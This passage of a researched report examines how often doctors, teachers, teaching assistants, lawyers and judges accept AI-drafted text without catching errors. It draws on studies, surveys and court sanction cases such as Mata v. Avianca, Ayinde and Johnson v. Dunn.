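Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% (15 physicians) agreed that they were safe to use. Since only one physician had corrected every error, at least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply that contained an error. Physicians' confidence in the drafts is therefore poor evidence that they catch the errors.

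This simulation is too small to give a precise miss rate. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. The researchers also chose the four errors themselves, and four are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a draft.

The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no history with them and nobody could be harmed. In their own clinics, they might be more careful, or more tired and short of time. The physicians often let wrong drafts through, but all 20 worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch.

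Errors were also fairly common in the simulation, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, physicians might miss an even larger share of errors when a system makes fewer of them.

### Which drafts do clinicians reject?

Physicians in Biro's simulation had to review every draft, but clinicians in live use can ignore a bad one and write a reply from scratch. Ignoring bad drafts should keep some errors out of replies, so the simulation's miss rate may overstate the risk in practice.

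How well clinicians' review protects patients depends on why they reject drafts, and inaccuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason. Stanford clinicians' comments on their pilot included 26 about the drafts' tone, 11 about their length and only nine about their accuracy. In New York, clinicians were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative, but a draft can have all these qualities and still mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Clinicians may therefore be better at rejecting drafts for poor style than for dangerous errors.

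Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that reviewers judged 7% of AI replies unsafe if left unedited, in a 2024 study that used invented messages from cancer patients. If clinicians used one draft in five regardless of its quality and missed two-thirds of the unsafe ones, about 0.9% of all replies would contain an unsafe AI error (7% × 20% × 67%), compared with 4.7% of replies that began from a draft (7% × 67%). Using fewer drafts would lower the first percentage but not the second. Both are rough illustrations, since they combine an old model's answers to invented patients with a miss rate from 20 physicians.

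Real drafts contain errors, but their frequency is uncertain. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 drafts written between October 2024 and January 2025 in Stanford's patient portal and found at least one error in 57. The researchers drew half of the sample from drafts that their error-detection software had flagged, so 57% is probably well above the rate among all drafts. They also counted unclear wording and departures from the clinic's usual procedures as errors, many of which would not harm a patient.

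The same Stanford dataset could help settle how often clinicians miss errors in live use. It contains 146,681 sets of a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply. Researchers could identify the replies that began from a faulty draft and check whether the error remained in the message sent to the patient.

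## How often do teachers and students use AI text unchanged?

Teachers on a feedback platform used mostly in Brazil sent 77.8% of its AI-drafted comments to students unchanged. That is about five times the share of visit notes that the Davis physicians left unedited. But the comments averaged only 43 words, and the teachers had decided whether each answer was right before the AI drafted a comment. Evidence about students is more limited because it comes from their own answers to surveys.

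### Short comments on short answers

The platform, Tutoria, works inside the classroom systems Moodle and Google Classroom. A teacher reads a student's answer to a short open question and tags all or part of it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. When the teacher clicks a button, a language model drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft as it is, edit it or replace it.

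*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 AI-generated feedback drafts with the comments that 117 teachers sent. The teachers left 1,050 drafts unchanged and edited 299.

An unedited comment on Tutoria therefore differs from an unedited visit note, because the teacher who sends it has at least judged the student's answer, even if they never read the comment. They may not have checked the explanation, though, and a model that correctly treats an answer as wrong can still explain the error badly. Nobody independent checked the comments, so the study doesn't show how often teachers missed a bad one.

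The tag did not always determine the final verdict either. In one case the draft congratulated the student on a correct statement, and the teacher wrote instead that the answer was very generic and incomplete. Either the draft gave more praise than the tag warranted or the teacher had a change of mind. Another teacher kept the verdict but added a warning about possible plagiarism, which the model had no way to detect.

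But teachers mostly shortened the comments. The drafts they edited averaged 48.4 words before editing and 41.0 afterwards, close to the 41.9-word average of the drafts they left unchanged.

Teachers also removed some of the explanation. Borchers and colleagues classed comments that add reasons or strategies as "high-information", and the number of these fell from 106 to about 85 among 177 distinct drafts that teachers revised. The shift is modest, and it is unclear whether it helped students. A long explanation can leave a student with little to work out, but a student who is lost may need it.

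### Did half the teachers never edit?

Of the 117 teachers, 60 edited at least one draft and 57 (49%) edited none. The paper's discussion puts that last group at more than half, but its results don't support that. A quarter of the teachers edited more than a third of their drafts, and the top tenth edited roughly two-thirds.

Many of the teachers probably handled too few drafts for these differences to show who is careful and who is careless. The average was 11.5 drafts per teacher with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few teachers handled a great many and most handled only a handful. If every teacher edited 22% of drafts at random, a teacher with only three drafts would still have a 47% chance (0.778³) of leaving all three alone and joining the group that "never edits". The overall 77.8% rate of unchanged drafts may mainly reflect the habits of the heaviest users.

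The dataset also combines controlled experiments with ordinary classes, covers subjects from high school chemistry to computer science, and includes two generations of language model (GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3). The paper doesn't report separate acceptance rates by setting, subject or model.

Borchers and colleagues also tested whether software could predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited draft and one unedited draft, their best model picked out the edited one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though the margin of error went as low as 54%. Teachers' decisions to edit therefore seem to depend in large part on things other than the draft, perhaps the student's answer, the teacher's habits or the time available.

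### Deliberately wrong grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Greece that tested how well teachers correct a grade that they can see is wrong. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw a student exercise in their own subject, with its five answers already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

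The proposed mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers that deserved 8, so 5 was too harsh, while the others saw one with a single correct answer that deserved 2, so 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. No AI had graded anything, so any difference between these two groups comes from the label.

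The outcome measured was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, which the paper calls the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points in either scenario.

| | Harsh mark | Lenient mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark | 8 | 2 |
| Proposed mark | 5 | 5 |
| Average gap, mark attributed to a colleague | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, mark attributed to AI | 1.584 | 1.813 |
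| Adjusted difference, AI minus colleague | +0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted difference of about 0.30 points divided by the colleague group's gap of about 1.39 points. The adjustment accounts for characteristics such as the teacher's subject, county, age and experience. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

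The 22% difference is in how far teachers' marks were from the fair one, not in how many teachers missed the error. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it at 5, or that everyone raised it to 6.5. The averages therefore don't show how many teachers missed the error or how many accepted the mark unchanged. They do show that teachers removed only about half of a three-point error on average, although they only had to count the correct answers.

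The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis that combined the two cases gives better evidence that they differ, because the label's effect in it was significantly larger for harsh marks.

The table also shows that, under both labels, teachers finished further from the fair mark when the proposed mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh. Perhaps they didn't want to give a student 2 out of 10. The paper's emphasis on harsh marks obscures this result.

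Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent, and they attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability. This explanation fits poorly with their own data, in which teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after entering a mark, so some may have been justifying their decision.

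The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. According to the paper, the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. The effect appeared even though the teachers were generally sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

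The survey took a median of 7.2 minutes and no real student's mark depended on it, so teachers may have taken less care than they would in class. But the task was far easier than ordinary marking, where the answers aren't labelled in advance and teachers reach the thirtieth script late in the evening. In October 2025, Goulas and colleagues registered a follow-up trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

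### Teaching assistants who could skip the comment

On many university courses, written comments on homework are optional, and a busy teaching assistant may give only a grade. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on one such course, in machine learning, at a private American university in autumn 2025. Eleven teaching assistants graded 2,828 homework answers. For a random half of the answers, they saw an AI-drafted comment after they had finished grading the answer.

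Having a draft led assistants to comment on more answers, 32.5% compared with 21.7% without one. Students rated the comments as about equally useful in both cases.

The paper reports that assistants used the draft, unchanged or edited, in 54% of the 458 answers on which they chose to comment. That is about 18% of all 1,410 drafts, close to the rates for patient messages in American health systems. Use fell over the semester, from 60% of comments on the first assignment and 78% on the second to 34% on the last.

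The paper doesn't report how often assistants accepted drafts unedited, but it compares drafts with final comments using ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. The average was 0.60, which Mahinpei and colleagues take as a sign that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. But the average includes comments that assistants said they had written without the draft, and these presumably lower it.

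Separate figures for two groups of assistants allow a rough correction. Graduate assistants used the draft for 82% of their comments and averaged a similarity of 0.76. Undergraduates used it for 41% and averaged 0.51. If both groups treated drafts the same way once they decided to use them, the figures imply a similarity of about 0.27 for comments written without a draft and 0.87 for comments based on one, which means the assistants can have changed little of the drafts they used.

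This estimate is approximate, and it fits the last assignment poorly. Similarity on that assignment averaged 0.62, although assistants reported using only a third of the drafts. Some may have borrowed more than they reported.

The data are too noisy to show much about whether drafts saved assistants time. Assistants spent no less time per character when they had a draft, which would fit careful reading, but the margin of error runs from 0.39 seconds less per character to 0.97 seconds more, and the average without drafts was only 0.27 seconds.

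Reading the draft sometimes helped assistants find their own mistakes. In 3.9% of cases, or about 55 answers, they said that after reading it they would have given a lower grade. Several told interviewers that the draft had helped them notice an error they had missed, especially in a long answer. They could do this because they had to grade before seeing the draft, so the two judgements were independent. Nobody checked whether the AI was right in all 55 cases, and a few assistants may have accepted a draft that was wrong.

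### An empty box and a filled-in verdict

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter on essays in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The course had 354 students, and its 11 teaching assistants used the system to give feedback on 1,366 essays between January and April 2025. Half the course sections had AI suggestions for the first assignment, and the other half had them for the second.

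For each marking criterion, FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences, decides whether the student has met the criterion and drafts a comment. One criterion, for example, was whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers both bear the burden of a tax. If the student hasn't met a criterion, the comment is usually a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer away.

The comment box starts empty, and the assistant has to click to insert the AI's comment, which they can then edit. But the AI's verdict on each criterion is already on the screen and stands unless the assistant clicks to reverse it.

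The one acceptance rate available comes from a university announcement. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports that assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's verdicts and changed the other 12%. If agreement only means that the assistant left the verdict unchanged, the 88% may include verdicts they never looked at. The figure also doesn't measure how often they sent the AI's comments unedited.

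Students who received feedback written with the AI's help produced revised essays that were better by half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. The gain was larger when assistants inserted more of the AI's critical comments. That link may not be causal, because an essay with many gaps attracts more comments and has more room to improve.

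The benefit may not have lasted beyond the essay. Students who had received AI-assisted feedback scored no better than the others on an optional quiz taken after they submitted their revisions. Lu and colleagues had spent months working with the course's instructors to make the marking criteria more explicit for the AI, and two instructors had reviewed its comments before the trial. A teacher who pastes an essay into a general chatbot gets a draft made without this preparation.

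### Comments trusted more than scores

Schoolteachers in a 2025 pilot made a similar distinction between an AI's written feedback and its scores, but they trusted the feedback more. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who used the Colleague AI platform with grades 8 to 12. Their students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI scored 92% of submissions in the typical classroom.

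Teachers described the AI's written comments as a useful first draft but distrusted its scores. One found that the tool had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10 points. Another complained that it deducted points for things not in the marking criteria. In one English class, the comments were so positive and the scores so low that students asked their teacher whether their grades were right.

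Of the 13 teachers who answered the survey, 57% called the AI feedback clear and usable, while 42% (only five or six people) said it was not useful, including 18% who found it incorrect or misleading. The study didn't measure how often teachers changed a comment or score before returning it.

Some AI comments reached students without a teacher's review. Teachers could let students see the AI's feedback immediately and resubmit their work before the teacher gave feedback. On average, only 8.7% of students resubmitted. A study that compared AI drafts with the feedback teachers returned would miss these comments, although students had already read them.

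Whether teachers will delegate grading to AI also depends on how it looks to students. In interviews reported in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), teachers who accepted AI grading generally required that the model have a standard to follow, such as marking criteria. Some government-school teachers refused even for quizzes with an answer key, so their main concern was evidently not whether they could check the AI's marks. One of these teachers expected students to see AI-assisted marking as a shortcut.

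### Students' own work

The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, from the British think tank the Higher Education Policy Institute, reported that 18% of undergraduates had included AI-generated text directly in their assessed work. The survey covered 1,041 full-time students in December 2024. Many more, 88%, had used generative AI in some way for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. They often used it to explain a concept or summarise an article. AI tools have improved and spread since then, so these figures may understate current use.

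The 18% is a share of students, so it can't be compared with the 77.8% on Tutoria, which is a share of texts. A student who pasted one AI-written paragraph into one essay counts the same as one who submits only AI text. Either may have edited the AI's text after pasting it in.

Self-reporting is also a problem. Many universities treat undisclosed AI text as misconduct, so some students will deny submitting it even in an anonymous survey. Others may answer honestly but disagree about what counts. A student who asks a chatbot to improve a rough paragraph they wrote may submit sentences written entirely by the AI and still regard the text as their own.

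When a teacher reviews a comment drafted by AI, the draft can be compared with the final version. But a student who uses a private chatbot account normally hands in only the finished essay, so a university would need the chat history or a record of the writing process to see how much of the AI's text the student kept.

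## How often do lawyers file unchecked AI text, and who answers for it?

No published study appears to have logged how practising lawyers edit AI drafts, so there is no figure for how often they accept one unchanged, as there is for visit notes and teachers' comments. Law firms keep their drafts confidential, and courts see only the finished document. The main evidence is court decisions about filings in which AI had invented a case, made up a quotation or misstated a ruling. In these decisions, courts have held the lawyers who signed the filings responsible, whichever tool they used.

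Such a decision shows that someone missed an error, but it reveals little about how much the lawyer edited the AI draft. These records will never include a lawyer who files a correct AI draft without reading it, but they may well include one who rewrites most of a brief and leaves in a single false quotation.

Surveys mostly measure AI use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. No survey with a sound sample seems to have measured how often lawyers check the output. Their answers would be hard to trust anyway, since lawyers know that the professional rules require checking.

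### A database of detected errors

*AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists decisions from courts and tribunals around the world. To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

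The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By October it had 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 alone, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

Most of the cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involved expert witnesses, judges and others.

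The table combines Vaquill's yearly counts for lawyers with counts for all US filers that Langham (2026) published through the Maryland State Bar Association.

| Year of decision | All US entries, as of late July 2026 | US entries involving a lawyer, as of 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

The growth may not have continued. In *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, Keckley (2026) reports new research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, but recent quarters can also look low because decisions take time to come to light.

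### Why the count gives no rate

The database can't show how often lawyers file unchecked AI errors, because it doesn't record how many AI-assisted documents they file or how many of those contain errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the errors are undercounted: many go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the legal databases. The 361 lawyer entries for 2026 could represent about 3,600 faulty filings if one in ten led to a listed decision, or about 36,000 if one in a hundred did.

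The matters that do appear are also a skewed sample. An opponent can catch an invented case in a minute or two by searching for it and finding nothing, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it did not establish, and the true share among faulty filings is probably higher.

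The count also depends on which cases a tracker includes. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives Charlotin's British total as 59 in June. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that reached 100 in late October, but that total includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

According to The Decoder, researchers ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged AI text in 18% of those from early 2026, compared with one in 800 from before 2023. Pangram detects AI wording but can't detect whether anyone checked it. People without lawyers may also have written many of the flagged complaints, so the share among lawyers could be well below 18%.

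### Which lawyers appear in the cases?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. In each case, the court or the opposing side had found inaccuracies in a lawyer's filing that were suspected or shown to come from AI. Pfefferkorn looked up the size of each lawyer's firm. Some cases involved more than one firm or office, so her sample had 129 firms and government offices.

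Lawyers practising alone made up 65 of the 129 (50.4%), and firms with two to 25 lawyers another 51 (39.5%). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times within 30 days.

The analysis can't establish whether small firms check less than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Small firms may also use AI for a larger share of their court work. On the other hand, a solo lawyer has no junior colleague to look up the citations before filing, and Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff as likely causes.

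Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. Vaquill's later count is similar, with ChatGPT or another GPT model in about 57 of the 117 lawyer entries that name a tool and products sold specifically to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT's lead may only reflect how many lawyers use it.

Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving people without lawyers, as well as those involving expert witnesses.

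### How often do the tools get the law wrong?

The best-known test of legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free?*, which Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. These tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results, which should make invented cases less likely. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six queries, and Westlaw's tool on a third.

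These figures, usually quoted as 17% to 33%, are now mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues tested versions from 2024, and some of their questions were deliberately difficult. The percentages are shares of questions asked, so they don't measure how many citations in a brief are wrong.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT hallucinated case citations. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of its default model and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of citations that were hallucinated fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

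Even the lower rate adds up over a whole document. If errors were independent, a draft with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate, and about a 49% chance at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in certain drafts, which would lower both figures. But the test didn't count real cases cited for the wrong point, and including them would raise both.

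Demir's experiment in October 2026 tested for that second kind of error. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (the legal points a case decides) the passage was citing it for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. The six general language models in the test still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Demir used fairly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better, but the result helps explain how a real case can be cited for an argument it has nothing to do with.

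Newer tools may produce fewer invented cases but still leave lawyers with plenty to check, because newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, according to Liu and colleagues. Lawyers caught with false citations have already told courts that they lacked the time to check.

### What a signature certifies

In American federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion and similar filing. People who represent themselves must sign their own filings. By presenting the document, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

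Rule 11 allows lawyers to sign documents they didn't write, as they have always done with work by junior colleagues, but it makes the signer responsible for inquiring into the contents. If a lawyer breaks the rule, their firm must normally share responsibility.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own professional rules, but courts cite it. As Vaquill notes, the amount of verification it requires depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) is therefore a little too strict when it summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to verify all AI outputs. Before giving material to a court, however, lawyers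 must review the analysis and the citations and correct any errors.

Under Opinion 512, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff follow the professional rules. A lawyer can therefore breach a duty without using the AI tool or signing the document.

### *Mata v. Avianca* (2023)

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in the federal court that took over the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the research.

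Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for cases that would help. The submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. LoDuca signed it on 1 March 2023, according to Midpage, a legal research service. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca pointed out that it couldn't find the cases, and in April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. That didn't verify them, because the same system had produced the draft.

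Judge Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He faulted the lawyers for failing in their duty as gatekeepers to ensure that their filings were accurate. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Because the court had raised the matter itself, Castel required proof of bad faith before penalizing the lawyers. He found it in their misleading statements and their deliberate avoidance of the truth after Avianca's warning. He indicated that the record would have looked quite different if they had confessed promptly. *Mata* is therefore weaker authority than its reputation suggests for punishing an honest lawyer who forgot to check.

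### *Ayinde* (2025)

The English High Court dealt with two sets of false citations together in June 2025. In the first, a homeless man named Frederick Ayinde had challenged the London Borough of Haringey over temporary housing. The junior barrister who drafted his claim cited five cases that did not exist. When Haringey's lawyers asked about them, the law centre representing Ayinde dismissed the problem as cosmetic and did not supply the cases.

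An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards Haringey's costs. The barrister denied knowingly using AI and said she had drawn the cases from her own records. The High Court rejected that explanation and concluded that she had either knowingly included false citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

Both possibilities met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison in England. But the court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and questions remained about who had trained and supervised her. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and referred the law centre's solicitor to the solicitors' regulator.

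In the second case, a businessman suing Qatar National Bank did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor apologised, and the court accepted that he had not known the citations were false but still referred him to his regulator.

The judgment requires lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, even if someone else did the research. The judges added that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure this happens, and that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so.

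### *United States v. Farris* (2026)

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns two briefs by Steven Howe, a lawyer the court appointed to represent John Farris at public expense. Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges in Kentucky and appealed the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. The ruling does not decide that appeal.

The court became suspicious because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from the company that owns Westlaw. Every authority the judges then questioned was real, but three of the quotations attributed to them were not. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier decisions, in one case stating that the court had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it.

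Howe admitted that he had told a staff member to upload documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then spent six hours working on the draft and adding to it, and followed the same process for the reply brief. He still missed the errors because he never properly checked the quotations against their sources.

The judges held that Howe fell short of his duties by having staff supervise the AI's work instead of doing it himself or assigning another lawyer. They gave him credit for answering candidly and for a 40-year career without discipline, but they removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent the opinion to the court's chief judge and the Kentucky bar for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

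### *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025)

In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama extended responsibility to more senior lawyers. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner who had been stabbed, was suing the state's former prisons commissioner, Jeff Dunn. Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, filed two motions that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

One of the three lawyers involved drafted the motions. Another, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, against the firm's AI policy. The third led the firm's practice group and had his name in the signature block, but he didn't check the citations either. He trusted experienced colleagues to do their work properly, as senior lawyers do every day.

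Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other pending cases. She had concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and responded quickly once the errors emerged. She also did not sanction two other lawyers on the team who had played no part in the citations.

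The practice group leader's position is the hardest of the three to judge. Delegation saves much less time if a senior lawyer must personally check every citation in every document bearing their name. But if trusting a colleague were a sufficient excuse, three people could handle a brief and each assume that another had checked it. Manasco's decision allows lawyers to delegate drafting, but they remain responsible for accuracy.

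When a lawyer from another state joins a case with the help of a local one, both can be punished for AI errors. In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a Mississippi judge disqualified and fined both the visiting and the local lawyer in June 2026, and barred the visiting lawyer from the court for two years, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The judge removed lawyers for both parties because both sides had filed briefs with AI errors in a dispute over legal fees, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026).

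### Can a lawyer blame the tool?

Courts have consistently rejected this defence, even when the tool came from an established legal publisher. The Sixth Circuit told Howe that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even if a trusted provider sells it, and cited the tests by Magesh and colleagues. Whether the provider owes the lawyer or the client compensation is a separate matter of negligence and product liability law.

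Ignorance is no longer much of an excuse either. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a brief that Claude had written. The clerk's warning should have prompted the lawyer to check every quotation, but he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

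What lawyers do after an error is found can greatly affect the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming when the court asked about it. The judges wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern in 2023 was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the consequences, while concealment, delay and blaming others often determine how severe they become.

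Many of the consequences are modest. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 116 (about 20%) recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment, with some recording both. The median payment was $3,000, a figure that includes both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon lawsuit where the lawyers had deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them. A typical payment may not deter a lawyer who saves many hours with AI and expects not to be caught.

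Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed that signers declare their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Lawyers already have these duties, so the main effect would be to remind them just before they sign.

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice their opponents' false citations. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, judges in at least two cases refused to award legal fees or grant relief to the side that had missed the false citations. Expecting lawyers to check their opponents' citations may catch more errors, but it makes clients pay to check the other side's work and complicates the rule that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it.

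### When the judge signs the error

Judges also sign drafts, often ones written by their clerks. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

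Neither judge initially said AI was involved. In October 2025, answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with the draft. Both said the documents had been released before their usual review was complete. A lawyer who gave that explanation would still be responsible for the filing, as Howe was, but Rule 11 applies to people who present documents to a court, not to judges.

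Judges can also adopt errors from a lawyer's draft. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court set aside a divorce ruling that relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order for the trial judge to sign, and the appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. By April 2026 one tracker of false citations already included 16 judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*

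Neals responded with a written AI policy for his staff. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft independently, and his staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final version before he signs.

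## Which users accept AI suggestions without checking them?

Experienced professionals accept fewer wrong AI suggestions than beginners do, but they still accept many. Physicians trained in AI also accept some. There is little evidence that some people habitually accept errors that their colleagues would catch.

Court records can't show who checks least, because they leave out the lawyers who checked their drafts and found the errors. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which suggestions are wrong, but these usually record only whether the final answer was right. Such data can't distinguish a beginner who studied a suggestion carefully but lacked the knowledge to see the mistake from an expert who never studied it.

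### Experience in reading mammograms

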